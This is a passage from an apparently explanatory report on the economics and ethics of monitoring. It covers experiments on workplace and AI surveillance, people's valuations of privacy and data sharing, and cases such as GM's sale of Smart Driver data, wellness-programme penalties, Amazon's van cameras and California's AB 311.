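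An average effect of zero can result from effects that cancel out. In a field experiment by Belot and Schröder, described by Herz and Zihlmann, monitored workers did better on the part of the job that the employer checked and worse on the part it didn't. Other research that Herz and Zihlmann summarise found that monitoring reduced employee theft, and that most workers worked less hard when a company monitored them less. Monitoring seems most useful when a job has one main output that is easy to check.

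Some experiments suggest that monitoring can encourage the misconduct it is meant to prevent. Thiel and colleagues (2023), in *Stripped of Agency*, first surveyed just over 100 American workers. Those who were monitored were more likely to take unapproved breaks, work slowly on purpose, damage property and steal. The survey could not show which came first, because employers may monitor more where staff already misbehave. Thiel and colleagues therefore gave 200 people a task on which they could cheat, and the half who were told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more.

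The researchers' explanation is that people who feel watched hand responsibility for their conduct to whoever is watching. The effect was weaker among people who thought their employer treated them fairly.

Burbano and Chiles (2021), in *Mitigating gig and remote worker misconduct*, found that gig workers misbehaved less after reading about the employer's social commitments or its code of ethics. Most of that improvement disappeared when the employer also told them it was monitoring them.

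The findings on theft are the opposite, and the likelihood of getting caught may explain the difference. A till system that flags missing cash makes theft hard to hide. General surveillance of someone's screen can still miss much cheating, and may remove part of their own reason not to cheat. No single experiment here compares the two, so this explanation is only plausible.

### Why some monitoring provokes less resistance

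How employers use the data seems to matter a great deal. In Equitable Growth's survey, poor health and well-being were much more common among workers who thought monitoring was meant to discipline them or discourage them from raising problems. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, a research summary, likewise reports that monitoring harms job satisfaction more when employers use it to punish. It also has worse effects when it is continuous or unpredictable.

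Surveys like these cannot rule out that employers who punish more also make people unhappy in other ways. Experiments by Schlund and Zitek (2024) address that problem and compare AI monitoring with human monitoring. In one, people brainstorming ideas for a theme park produced fewer when they believed an AI system was monitoring them than when they believed a person was. In another, participants imagined working in a call centre that analysed their calls. They felt AI analysis took away more of their autonomy than human analysis did, except when the purpose was to help them improve. An imagined job is weaker evidence than a real one, but the result agrees with the surveys.

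Workers can't always tell in advance whether monitoring will be used to coach or punish them, because the same record of a hard brake or a slow phone call can lead to training or dismissal. In Nairobi, matatu owners could have used their data to fire drivers, but the researchers counted only 26 separations among all the matatus during the study. Drivers could see within weeks that the tracker mostly led to a new bargain with the owner.

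Ravid and colleagues found better attitudes among workers whose employers monitored transparently and less invasively. The gig-work experiments separated those two features. Disclosing the policy made workers more willing to accept light monitoring but did not reduce their concerns about heavy monitoring. Workers may be reacting to the content of the policy, since a clear statement that the software takes a webcam photo every few minutes would confirm what they feared.

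Letting workers remove sensitive information from heavy monitoring did not significantly reduce their concerns either. One possible reason is unravelling, where an employer may wonder what was in a deleted screenshot, so deleting it is risky. Workers also have to look through the records themselves. Collecting less data avoids both problems. The insurer that promised to limit its use of location data attracted more drivers and asked nothing of them in return.

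Workers can also influence monitoring before it begins, if they have enough bargaining power. In the Equitable Growth survey, 85% of unionised workers reported monitoring, compared with 64% of other workers. But 65% of the unionised workers said their employer used the technology to protect health and safety, compared with 37% of the rest. The survey doesn't show that unions caused this difference, because unions are more common in some industries, and those industries may have more dangerous machinery to monitor. The results are still evidence against the idea that workers with more say will simply keep monitoring out.

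## Choice experiments and surveys: the price of not being watched

Few workers get to choose between the same job with and without monitoring, so their behaviour seldom shows how much extra pay would compensate for monitoring. In a choice experiment, people choose between hypothetical jobs instead. Suppose job A pays $20 an hour with constant surveillance, and job B pays $18 with none. Someone who picks B values freedom from surveillance at $2 an hour or more. If the same person would switch to A once B's wage fell to $16, they value it at less than $4.

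One person's answers give only a range, so researchers show many pairs of jobs to many people, vary the wages and conditions at random, and calculate how much each difference shifts the choice. Suppose surveillance makes people 24 percentage points less likely to pick a job, and each extra 1% of pay makes them 1.5 points more likely to pick it. An employer would have to pay 24/1.5 = 16% more to offset the surveillance.

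### Surveillance as a pay cut

The 24 and 1.5 are invented, but the 16% comes from *Worker Voice, Surveillance, and Remote Work* (Lewis, 2023), a study of current and former clients of an employment centre in Holyoke, Massachusetts. Each participant chose between two full-time jobs up to nine times, imagining that both matched their current job except for the listed differences. Lewis set the wages close to what the person already earned. The jobs also differed at random in surveillance, remote work and three ways for staff to be heard: a union, a human resources department that asks for suggestions, and a group in which staff and managers discuss problems.

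In every job in Lewis's study, the employer tracked work quality and weekly productivity, so the study did not compare surveillance with no monitoring. In some jobs, the employer also used audio, video, GPS and software surveillance to track when, where and how people worked, including their conversations with colleagues. On average, participants treated this additional surveillance as equivalent to a 16% pay cut, and the option of working remotely as equivalent to a 13% raise. At the sample's median wage of $26 an hour, a 16% cut is about $4.20 an hour.

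The gig workers on Mechanical Turk and Prolific wanted less than half as much in dollars as the other group, but a much larger share of their low pay. Which group minded monitoring more depends on whether we compare dollars or shares of pay, and the two groups were also pricing different kinds of monitoring.

Participants valued the union at about 3% of wages, the more attentive human resources department at 4% and the discussion group at 5%. All three together would not have made up for the surveillance. A union also did not make surveillance noticeably easier to accept, but Lewis's job descriptions did not mention whether the union had any influence over it.

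The experiment also tested whether people want to work from home mainly to escape the boss. Heavy surveillance lowered the value of remote work by only about 2% of wages. If escaping the boss were the main reason, surveillance would have removed almost all of that value.

Workers differed widely in how much they minded surveillance. In a second statistical model, Lewis put its average cost at 19% of wages, with a standard deviation of 19 points. If preferences follow a bell curve, as that model assumes, about one worker in six doesn't mind heavy surveillance or even prefers it, and another one in six minds it at least twice as much as the average. An employer hiring for a new, heavily monitored workplace might recruit mostly from the first group without paying much extra, but one that introduces surveillance to an existing workforce will have workers from both groups. Participants over 40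 put the cost of surveillance at 18% of wages, compared with 12% for younger participants.

The employment centre emailed nearly 85,000 people, and 2,614, about 3%, answered. They were older and far more educated than the centre's usual clients, and 38% had no job at the time. When Lewis reweighted the sample to resemble the population of Massachusetts, most estimates grew. But reweighting cannot correct for everything. For example, people with strong feelings about how employers treat them may have been more willing to answer a survey about it.

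Participants also didn't have to live on the lower wage. To check whether people were paying attention, Lewis looked at pairs of jobs that happened to differ only in pay, and 85% of participants picked the better-paid one. Someone clicking at random would get this right half the time, so as many as 30% may have been guessing. Adjusting for inattention made the estimates slightly larger. The choices bore some relation to real life, since people whose own jobs involved surveillance minded it less. They may have taken those jobs because they didn't much mind it, or got used to it afterwards.

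A bigger difference from real life is that employers rarely describe their surveillance so plainly. Only 9% of Lewis's participants believed that software tracked their devices at work, and 7% that someone tracked their location or movements. In other surveys Lewis cites, the figure for digital surveillance is usually above 30%. Lewis suggests that many participants may have been monitored without knowing it. If so, the 16% is what workers would want if they knew they were being monitored, and employers who don't tell them may pay much less.

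### Real payments for real data

Experiments in which people share their data don't rely on hypothetical answers. In the experiment that separated intrinsic from instrumental preferences, Lin asked people to share personal details with a company. Lin collected the details before asking for permission to share them, so the results include the details people refused to share. The offers varied in how much they paid and in how much people stood to gain or lose from what the details revealed.

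The average price that reflected only a dislike of sharing in itself ranged from $0.14 to $2.37 per detail, depending on the kind of detail. The most reluctant 5% wanted at least $2.19 for the cheapest kind and $5.08 for the most expensive. Lin calculated that a company might have to pay as much as $29.72 a person to get full profiles from a representative group. A payment that satisfies the average person can therefore leave out a minority who might accept a larger one.

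Intrinsic preferences also varied more from person to person than instrumental ones did, so they largely determined who refused. Some people who would have gained by revealing their details kept them private. These findings may not apply as well to a car insurer's customers, because the sums in Lin's experiment were small, while a driver may gain or lose hundreds of dollars, which gives instrumental motives more weight.

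The price also depends on what the recipient may do with the data. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, a study in *Management Science*, tested secondary use with 1,188 people from a Cornell University participant pool. They answered 50 personality questions and saw their scores next to their real name and email address. They then considered four offers, in varying order, to sell this profile to anonymous participants for between one cent and $2.99. One of the offers would take effect.

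| Who would receive the profile | Share who refused every price |
|---|---|
| One person | 21% |
| 30 people | 29% |
| One person who could profit from it | 37% |
| One person who could sell it to a third party | About 40% |

A single recipient who could resell the profile put off more people than 30 who could only read it. Participants seem to have objected to someone else trading in information about them, perhaps because they thought it unfair or felt that the profile still belonged to them. If they had simply disliked being observed, the 30 readers should have bothered them more. Fear of an unknown outside company was not the main reason either, because about as many refused when the third party was another person in the study.

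Part of the difference came from seeing several offers in a row. Among the first offers people saw, the prospect of resale still increased refusals, but people were no longer detectably more likely to refuse one reseller than 30 readers. A customer at a sign-up screen usually sees only one offer, so the first offers are probably a better guide to what companies can expect. No offer paid more than $2.99, and some of those who refused might have accepted $20.

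### How the offer changes the price

The layout of an offer can change the price people ask even when the terms stay the same. In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2024) asked 5,028 US Facebook users how much they would charge the researchers and advertisers for five kinds of data (their profile page, posts, likes, friends list and answers to the survey itself). For each kind, participants answered yes or no to a list of prices and then typed the lowest sum they would take. There was a 2% chance that the researchers would carry out one of the trades at a randomly drawn price, so participants had no incentive to exaggerate.

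Some participants saw a list of prices with "yes" already selected beside each one, others saw "no" selected, and a third group saw neither selected. The list ran from $0 to $50 for some and from $50 to $100 for others. Neither the preselected answers nor the price range changed what anyone could earn. Everyone knew that the real offer would fall between $0 and $95, and they could type any figure.

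When "yes" was already selected and people had to opt out, they asked for 22% less than when they had to opt in. The lower price list reduced what people asked for by 37%, an example of anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards the first numbers they see. In dollars, the default made a difference of about $5 and the price list about $16, against an average price of $54 when answers above $100 count as $100. The percentages depend on how the researchers treat very high answers, and range from 14% to 22% for the default and 37% to 53% for the price list in Lin and Strulov-Shlain's 2023 version.

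These prices were not arbitrary, though. People asked more for their friends list than for their posts, and more for a long history of posts and likes than for a short one. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people rank different kinds of data than of any particular dollar value. The same probably applies to Lewis's results. The finding that avoiding heavy surveillance was worth more to people than remote work is more likely to hold elsewhere than the exact 16%.

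Low prices also had a drawback for the buyer. With the lower list, 21.2% of answers refused sharing at any price, compared with 15.5% with the higher one. Lin and Strulov-Shlain suggest that the low prices may have provoked some people. Others may have wanted more than the list offered and chosen "never" to avoid working out a figure.

The people most easily influenced tended to be younger, poorer and less educated, and they also asked for less to begin with. A company that designs its offer to sign up as many people as possible may therefore get a larger but less representative group. Similarly, when car insurers preselect telematics in their online quotes, the drivers who join because of that default may not be typical.

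*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) tested cookie banners during people's ordinary web browsing. These banners ask visitors to accept cookies, small files that websites can use to track them. When a banner showed all the options equally, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Hiding an option behind an extra click led many people to choose one that was easier to reach, but changing the order or colours of the buttons had little effect.

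Many people closed the banner without choosing anything. In the 2026 version of *Designing Consent*, a large share of participants thought that closing it meant rejecting cookies, although most American websites treat it as acceptance. A company can therefore count people as agreeing when they believed they had refused. The same version estimates that a single browser setting would serve people much better than even the best-designed banners, mainly because they wouldn't have to answer the same question on every site.

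### Why worried people still share

People often say they care about privacy and then do little to protect it. According to Zou's *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), experiments in *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) found that small incentives and small inconveniences had more effect than stated preferences on whether people protected their data. Zou found a similar gap among 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

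*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Of these, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 27% their mental health.

One explanation is that people do value privacy, but less than what they get for giving it up. Someone who finds a lump late at night may consider a question about it highly sensitive and still want an answer straight away. But this doesn't describe everyone, since about a fifth of the Cornell participants refused to sell their profile even to a single reader, and 18% of the answers in the Facebook experiment were refusals at any price.

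Zou prefers a second explanation, that people lack information. About 60% of users did not know whether their assistant's provider trained its models on their conversations. Zou counted how many of five protective measures, such as using temporary chats or deleting history, each person took. Those who knew the training policy took 0.34 more measures than those who didn't, while each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more. Zou concludes that protective behaviour depends on knowledge rather than concern.

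That conclusion goes too far because it compares the full effect of knowing the policy with the effect of a single step on the concern scale. Moving all four steps from the bottom of the scale to the top adds about 0.67 measures, roughly twice the effect of knowing the policy. Causation may also run the other way, because people who want to protect themselves have a reason to look up the policy. The *Management Science* experiment is better evidence that information matters, since the same people became less willing to share when they learned about resale.

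A third possibility is that people care and know the risks but are resigned, doubting that anything they do will help. Tran and colleagues' respondents mostly doubted that their chats would stay private, rating that statement 40 on average on a scale where 50 is neutral, but they kept using ChatGPT. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), some women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health described a general sense of resignation. Others in the study trusted the company, left out personal details or thought the risk didn't apply to them, for instance because they lived in a state without restrictions.

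Making refusal easy helps to separate these explanations, because people held back by effort should then refuse tracking, while people who don't care about it should still accept. In the cookie experiment, more people rejected tracking when the reject button was visible than when it was hidden, so effort had been holding some of them back. More than half still accepted everything, which suggests that for cookies, at least, many people don't mind enough to refuse. Complete resignation is also hard to reconcile with the extra drivers who joined after their insurer's promise about location data, since they evidently believed the promise meant something.

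### What AI users would pay to avoid

Zou also ran a choice experiment on AI subscriptions, designed like Lewis's experiment on jobs. Six times, each user chose one of two invented plans or neither. The plans differed at random in their monthly price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Removing human review raised the chance of choosing a plan by 11.6 percentage points, and each extra dollar a month lowered it by about one point. Users therefore valued having no human review at about $11 a month.

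| What the user avoids | Average value per month | For tasks that are not sensitive | For highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | Little difference | Little difference |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

Jin and Vasserman's estimate of $93 for half a year of monitored driving comes to $15.50 a month. This is close to Zou's figure, but it comes from real decisions and includes the effort of driving more gently, while Zou's users were not spending their own money. Zou's estimates also exclude responses that chose neither plan, so they miss anyone who would rather do without an assistant than accept either offer.

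Zou, who works for Profound, reads the results as showing that people are far more troubled by a person reading their words than by a model learning from them. That seems right, but it doesn't show that people would accept automated monitoring, because training a model on a conversation is different from having software check it for wrongdoing. Zou's plans didn't include automated checks, risk scores or reports to the police, so none of the three prices applies to those practices. Schlund and Zitek's workplace experiments give further reason for doubt, since participants mostly minded AI monitoring more than human monitoring.

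People also distinguish between what they have typed into a chatbot and their other digital data. Tran and colleagues asked whether users would give a chatbot access to various data in return for more personal answers, or for a premium plan worth $200 a month. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).

| Data the chatbot could use | For more personal answers | For the $200-a-month plan |
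|---|---|---|
| Chat history | 63 | 61 |
| Search history | 35 | 37 |
| Apps and data on the device | 21 | 27 |
| Email | 17 | 25 |

Respondents' answers about sharing search history, email and device access varied widely, so some people must have been willing, although Tran and colleagues say that respondents "uniformly" rejected it. The $200 is also the premium plan's list price, and most respondents would probably value the plan at much less, since only about 2% had ChatGPT's most expensive plan and nearly three quarters used a free account. Someone who refused the offer might still accept $200 in cash.

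In the main part of the survey, each person read 30 short descriptions of someone receiving their ChatGPT conversations and rated how appropriate the sharing was. The recipient might be a hospital, an insurance company or a government agency, and the purpose might be advertising, fighting terrorism or assessing mental health. Neither the recipient nor the purpose made a detectable difference to the ratings, but procedure did. Ratings were about four points lower, out of 100, when nobody had told respondents about the collection than when someone had asked for their consent in advance. Leaving in identifying details lowered ratings by another two points.

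Tran and colleagues emphasise consent, but people who had only been told about the collection rated it about as highly as those who had been asked. Obtaining consent, anonymising conversations and removing identifying details made sharing with an American hospital less objectionable, but the average score was still about 41, below neutral.

Surprisingly, the recipient made no difference here, even though people reacted strongly to a potential reseller in the *Management Science* experiment and to human reviewers in Zou's. The format may explain this, since each description varied seven things at once and someone judging the thirtieth may have stopped reading closely. People may also object so strongly to conversations leaving the chatbot company that the destination hardly matters.

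Interviews and online discussions give a better idea of what people fear from AI oversight, but they don't show how many people fear it. In the study of women's health questions, nine participants worried that the government could access conversations about subjects such as abortion. Some thought certain words or the user's location might cause the system to flag a conversation as criminal. Others expected chatbots to treat abortion like any other subject, or to handle it with extra care.

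Disclosing human review can change what people are willing to type. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) describes a user of Google's chatbot Bard (now Gemini) who had read its notice that human reviewers process conversations and advised others not to enter anything private. Some users complained that ChatGPT had no similar warning, so people might confide in it without realising that someone at the company could read what they wrote.

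## Cases where monitoring was rejected, withdrawn or banned

Some chatbot users don't realise that an employee of the company may read what they type. Similarly, between 2016 and 2024, many General Motors (GM) drivers did not know that GM could track how they drove and sell the records. Millions had allowed this by choosing "I accept" on a screen when they got their cars.

### General Motors' Smart Driver

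The tracking programme, Smart Driver, was a feature of OnStar, GM's in-car service for emergency help and other assistance. It gave drivers badges, "streaks" and advice based on their trips, and GM presented it as a tool for people to assess their own driving.

Most people joined at the dealership. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, later investigated how GM signed them up. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, buyers went through three screens:

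1. The opening screen asked them to accept OnStar's terms. Anyone who tried to decline got a warning that this would switch off all services, including automatic crash response.
2. The next screen combined Smart Driver with alerts about things like low tyre pressure and theft. It had one "accept" button and one "decline" button, so a buyer who wanted the alerts had to take the tracking too. It did not mention that GM would sell the data.
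3. The last screen summarised what the buyer had agreed to. It listed the notifications but left out Smart Driver.

GM also told dealers to describe Smart Driver as one of several vehicle health notifications, although it had nothing to do with maintenance. *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that dealership staff allegedly got bonuses for enrolling people. One customer who learned of the tracking later told GM, "Had I been aware of it, I definitely would not have selected it."

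GM's privacy statement, which buyers could read from the opening screen, did mention sharing data with providers of usage-based insurance when a customer had chosen a service from such a company or authorised it to request the data. The FTC argued that a reasonable customer would expect GM to ask again before sharing anything.

GM sold two sets of data. One recorded a car's location every three seconds from the moment the driver switched on the ignition, and was precise enough to follow the car around a hospital parking garage. GM eventually collected this data from about nine million OnStar vehicles and licensed it to Wejo, a British data company, and later to Jacobs, an American consulting firm. With GM's approval, both passed it on to other companies for uses such as planning roads, analysing outdoor advertising and choosing sites for shops.

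The other set of records came from Smart Driver members and caused most of the financial harm. It covered hard braking, rapid acceleration, speeds over 80 miles per hour and seat belt use. GM sold these records to Verisk and LexisNexis, which compile reports on consumers for insurers. Some drivers learned of the reports only when an insurer denied them coverage, cancelled their policy or raised their premium.

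Snapshot records much the same behaviour as Smart Driver did, but its customers accept the monitoring in return for a likely discount. Smart Driver members did not know that their driving could affect their premiums, so they had no financial reason to drive more gently. Jin and Vasserman estimated that safer driving accounted for most of the net gain from monitoring. Smart Driver therefore helped insurers identify risky drivers but probably did little to make the roads safer.

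The New York Times exposed the sales in March 2024. It described Kenn Dahl, a Chevrolet driver near Seattle whose premium had risen by 21%. Dahl asked LexisNexis for its report on him and received 258 pages, including details of hundreds of trips. GM stopped supplying Verisk and LexisNexis on 20 March, but kept sending driving records to Jacobs until 5 April. It closed Smart Driver in June.

The FTC announced its complaint against GM in January 2025 and issued its final *Decision and Order* on 13 January 2026. The order bars GM for five years from giving drivers' location or behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' express consent before collecting such data, with exceptions for emergencies, safety repairs and some research.

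The order sets a much higher standard for consent than GM's screens met. GM must explain, separately from its privacy policy, what it will collect, why, who will receive it and how to withdraw. Each unrelated feature needs its own consent, so GM can no longer bundle consent to tracking with consent to tyre alerts. Closing a consent window does not count as agreement. GM also may not make a product worse for people who refuse, unless the product needs the data to work. This resembles the rule in Chen's model that a company must provide free service to people who refuse.

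GM neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC called GM's conduct an "egregious betrayal of consumers' trust", but the order included no fine. GM settled with California for $12.75 million in May 2026 and with a coalition of 36 attorneys general for $220 million in October. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said in *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (Oregon Department of Justice, 2026) that GM had promised not to share data with insurers without permission and then sold it anyway.

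The coalition also alleged that GM had wrongly told more than 370,000 customers that they were not in Smart Driver and that it was not monitoring them. Smalley reports that GM then allegedly removed these customers from the programme without telling them about the mistake, and left their data with the brokers and insurers. GM said in response to the settlement that it had ended Smart Driver in 2024 and had since strengthened its privacy practices.

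GM earned about $20 million nationwide from the sales, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's *General Motors to Pay $12.75M to Settle California Consumer Protection Lawsuit* (2026). The two state settlements cost it more than eleven times as much. The coalition's case concerned nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*, so GM made roughly $2 per driver. Even if the disutility of Smart Driver was only a tenth of Jin and Vasserman's $93 estimate, GM did not earn enough to pay drivers to agree, so the business probably depended on drivers not knowing about it.

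In California, insurers could not legally use GM's data to set premiums (Insurance Journal, *GM to pay $12.75 Million to Settle California Driver Privacy Probe*, 2026), but prosecutors still treated the sale of the data as a serious wrong. Their objection did not depend on the person losing money, and neither did that of the Cornell participants who refused to let a buyer resell their profile.

### Other carmakers and insurers

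GM still faces other claims. Texas sued it in 2024, and that case was continuing in October 2026. Arkansas also had a case open in May 2026, according to *California announces landmark US $12.75 million CCPA settlement with General Motors*, by the law firm White & Case. A federal class action on behalf of about 16 million drivers had not settled by mid-2026, according to *GM OnStar Data Privacy Lawsuits & $12.75M CA Settlement*, on the claims-tracking site OpenClassActions.

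Other carmakers sold similar data for even less. In July 2024, US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey reported that Honda had received about $26,000 for data from 97,000 cars, or 26 cents a car. Hyundai had received about $1 million for data from 1.7 million cars, or 61 cents each.

In January 2025, Texas sued the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity, alleging that Arity had paid the makers of phone apps such as Life360 to include software that recorded people's movements. Texas said the resulting database covered more than 45 million Americans. Someone who installed an app to keep track of their family could therefore end up supplying driving data to an insurer.

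Philip Siefke, a Florida driver, sued Toyota and Progressive in April 2025. According to the lawsuit, Siefke declined Progressive's Snapshot monitoring programme while buying insurance online, then saw a message showing that Progressive already had driving data from Siefke's Toyota. If that is right, declining Snapshot did not stop Progressive from getting much the same information from the carmaker. Take-up figures would also be harder to interpret, since they count people like Siefke as unmonitored.

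### Wellness programmes: charges for saying no

Penn State University's 2013 wellness programme required employees and their insured spouses to fill in an online health questionnaire, have a biometric screening and certify that they would get a physical examination. Employees who did not comply would pay an extra $100 a month for health insurance.

Employees had not agreed to questions about their private lives when they signed up for health insurance. The questionnaire, run by WebMD, covered topics like stress over money and relationships, and asked women whether they planned to become pregnant. Matthew Woessner, a political scientist at the university, called for civil disobedience, and more than 2,000 people signed a petition against the programme. The university suspended the charge in September 2013, before it was due to start, but kept encouraging employees to take part.

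Penn State's tasks were similar to those in the Illinois trial, where 37% of volunteers turned down $200 for a screening and a questionnaire. The Illinois volunteers lost nothing they already had by refusing, but refusing at Penn State would have cost $1,200 a year. People often feel a loss more sharply than a gain of the same size, which may partly explain the revolt. But the Penn State charge was six times the Illinois payment, recurred every year and came with more intrusive questions, so the comparison cannot show how much the label "surcharge" mattered.

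In West Virginia, the state agency that insures public employees planned to use Go365, a wellness app from the insurer Humana. Members would earn points for healthy activities, including steps recorded by a phone or fitness tracker. Katie Endicott, a high school teacher, told the New York Times that people who did not use the app or did not earn enough points would pay a $500 penalty for the year. Teachers' pay was among the lowest for teachers in the country, and they saw their health insurance as part of it. Many also considered the app invasive.

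The state gave in and made the app voluntary in early 2018. Teachers in all 55 counties still went on strike that February, mainly over pay and the cost of health insurance, and returned to work in March after winning a 5% raise. The app added to their anger, but it cannot have been the main cause, since the state had dropped the penalty before they walked out. The strike is better evidence that monitoring can worsen an existing dispute than that people will strike over monitoring alone.

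Neither case settled how large a reward or penalty can be before taking part stops being voluntary. US disability law generally allows a wellness programme to ask workers for medical information only if they provide it voluntarily. In 2016, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against job discrimination, issued rules that treated a programme as voluntary if the reward or penalty was no more than 30% of the cost of health insurance for one person.

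In KFF's 2016 survey, single coverage cost an average of $6,435, of which the worker paid $1,129. The maximum penalty would have been about $1,930, raising the average worker's own payment to $3,059.

AARP, an organisation for older Americans, sued the EEOC. In *AARP v. EEOC* (2017), federal judge John Bates ruled that the agency had not given a good reason for choosing 30%. It had borrowed the figure from health insurance rules, which served a different purpose, and had not explained why a worker facing that penalty was still free to refuse. Bates later struck down the incentive rules, effective from the start of 2019.

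The judge did not decide whether 30% is coercive, or name a lower limit. In January 2021, the EEOC proposed allowing only token rewards, such as a water bottle, for most such programmes, but withdrew the proposal within weeks. Employers have therefore had to guess what a court would accept. Yale University, which charged employees $25 a week for staying out of its programme, agreed in 2022 to pay $1.29 million to settle a lawsuit.

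Economists can't supply a single limit either, because a $1,930 penalty may mean little to a surgeon but leave a cleaner with no real choice. Setting the limit as a share of pay would solve part of this problem, but workers would still differ in how much they minded the questions.

### Amazon's delivery vans

In early 2021, Amazon began putting Netradyne cameras in its delivery vans. Each unit had four lenses, one facing the driver. Its software checked for signs of danger, such as hard braking, running a stop sign or looking away from the road, and could give spoken warnings. Amazon said that accidents fell by 48% in a trial, but the trial was not randomised, so other changes may account for some of the fall.

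The drivers worked for small contractors, not Amazon. In March 2021, Motherboard, a technology news site, reported that they had to sign a form agreeing to the collection of biometric information, including a photograph to confirm their identity, or lose their jobs. The form made the terms clearer than GM's screens had, but drivers had little choice because the only way to refuse was to stop delivering for Amazon.

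Several US senators questioned Amazon about the cameras, and some drivers objected that they would have no privacy in a van where they spent the whole working day. One of them, whom the Thomson Reuters Foundation identified only as Vic, quit. Other drivers later told Motherboard that the system penalised them for checking a mirror or for being too close to a car that had just cut them off. These penalties affected drivers' scores, which could cost them or their employers a bonus.

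Amazon kept the cameras, so the signatures show that most drivers preferred the job with a camera to no job, but not whether they would have chosen a camera if the job hadn't required one. Some may have valued footage that could clear them after a crash, as careful matatu drivers in Nairobi valued a record of their driving. To find out, Amazon would have had to let drivers work without a camera and see who still wanted one.

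### California's rule and Assembly Bill 311

California is the only US state that bars insurers from using telematics to set car insurance rates. The ban comes from Proposition 103, which 51% of voters approved in 1988. The measure requires insurers to base premiums mainly on a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of experience, and to give good drivers a 20% discount. Insurers may still track miles because mileage is an approved factor (Sumagaysay, 2026, *Proposal would allow drivers to trade personal data*).

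The 1988 vote is poor evidence that Californians reject driving scores, because they were voting on high premiums and hardly anyone had heard of telematics.

Assembly Bill 311, introduced by Tina McKinnor, would have let drivers choose to have telematics count towards their driving record, on much better terms than Smart Driver offered. According to CalMatters' *AB 311* (2026), insurers would have needed written consent and could not have forced drivers to take part or penalised them for refusing. The bill would also have barred insurers from collecting biometrics, audio, video or unrelated location data.

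Its supporters argued mainly on road safety grounds. Damian Kevitt, who lost a leg after being hit by a car and founded the group Streets Are For Everyone, told senators that drivers improve when they have money at stake. He cited the AAA trial and the first Snapshot trial. Both had insurance industry backing, but they were randomised and support his claim for people who volunteer.

Kevitt also said the bill would encourage people to put their phones down. The evidence for this is weaker, because most insurance discounts are based on overall driving, and a reward based on overall driving did not reduce phone use in the AAA trial.

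The state's Insurance Department opposed the bill. It feared that insurers could escape responsibility when an outside telematics company broke the law. It also said that savings for consumers were unproven, citing Maryland's figures on premium changes, which are inconclusive.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Oppose AB 311* (2026) objects that, under the bill, someone who had never had a crash or a ticket could opt in to monitoring, get a poor score and lose the 20% good-driver discount after the first term. If their premium before the discount was $1,000, their payment would rise by 25%, from $800 to $1,000. Only people who opted in would run this risk, but many might expect a programme advertised as a discount to leave their existing one alone.

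The Consumer Federation also objected that insurers could keep their scoring formulas confidential and would not have to test them for racial bias. It said telematics programmes showed some promise for road safety and did not oppose them in principle. Carmen Balber of Consumer Watchdog, whose founder wrote Proposition 103, took a harder line, arguing that telematics scores are private by nature and so conflict with a law that requires insurers to make public everything that goes into a rate.

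A ban on penalising refusers would not by itself have prevented unravelling. As careful drivers left for monitored policies, insurers could have asked the Insurance Department to approve higher rates for unmonitored policies without calling them a penalty. How well the ban protected refusers would have depended on whether the department agreed.

A Senate committee approved the bill by 8 votes to 0 in June 2026. In August, the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills will cost the state, held it back, so it died for the year without reaching the full Senate. In Capitol Weekly's *Driving data bill stalls…again*, Senator Roger Niello said the likely reason was the cost of regulating the programmes. The Insurance Department put that cost at $3.62 million a year in the long run, or about 13 cents for each of California's roughly 27 million licensed drivers.

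In *Bill that would have allowed insurers to track driving habits dies*, Darmiento (2026) instead emphasises strong opposition from consumer and privacy groups. Both may have mattered. Neither shows how many Californians would have joined, and the state has no take-up figures because insurers there cannot offer to track driving habits.

### Why some programmes ended and others survived

Except in California, which had never allowed the product, each case began with an organisation that wanted people's data and had some way to get them to agree.

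| Case | Cost of refusing | Main objections | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Driver | Vehicle alerts offered on the same screen | Hidden tracking; sale of data that insurers used | GM closed it |
| Penn State | $1,200 a year | The charge; intimate questions | University suspended the charge |
| West Virginia | $500 a year | The penalty; having to use the app | State made it voluntary |
| Amazon vans | The job | Constant filming; unfair alerts | Amazon kept the cameras |

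Secondary use of data did the most damage where people had the least reason to expect it. Smart Driver members might have accepted tracking for their own benefit, and some would probably have joined an insurance programme that used the same sensors, but GM never gave them that choice. Clearer consent screens would have solved this problem, though GM would also have lost many of its members.

The employees at Penn State and the teachers in West Virginia knew what refusing would cost and objected to it, so better disclosure would not have satisfied them. Their employers could call the lower price a reward for taking part, but people who had already been paying that price saw the change as a fine. An employer that offers a new payment for accepting monitoring, and leaves existing prices alone, avoids this grievance. Employees may still quietly decline to take part, as Jones and colleagues found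 in Illinois.

The Amazon drivers had perhaps the strongest reason to object, since they were on camera all day and could lose their jobs if they refused, but they had the least success. This is probably because they had less bargaining power. The teachers could close every public school in the state, whereas the drivers were spread across many small contractors and Amazon could replace those who left. The outcome of a dispute is therefore a poor measure of how much people mind being monitored.

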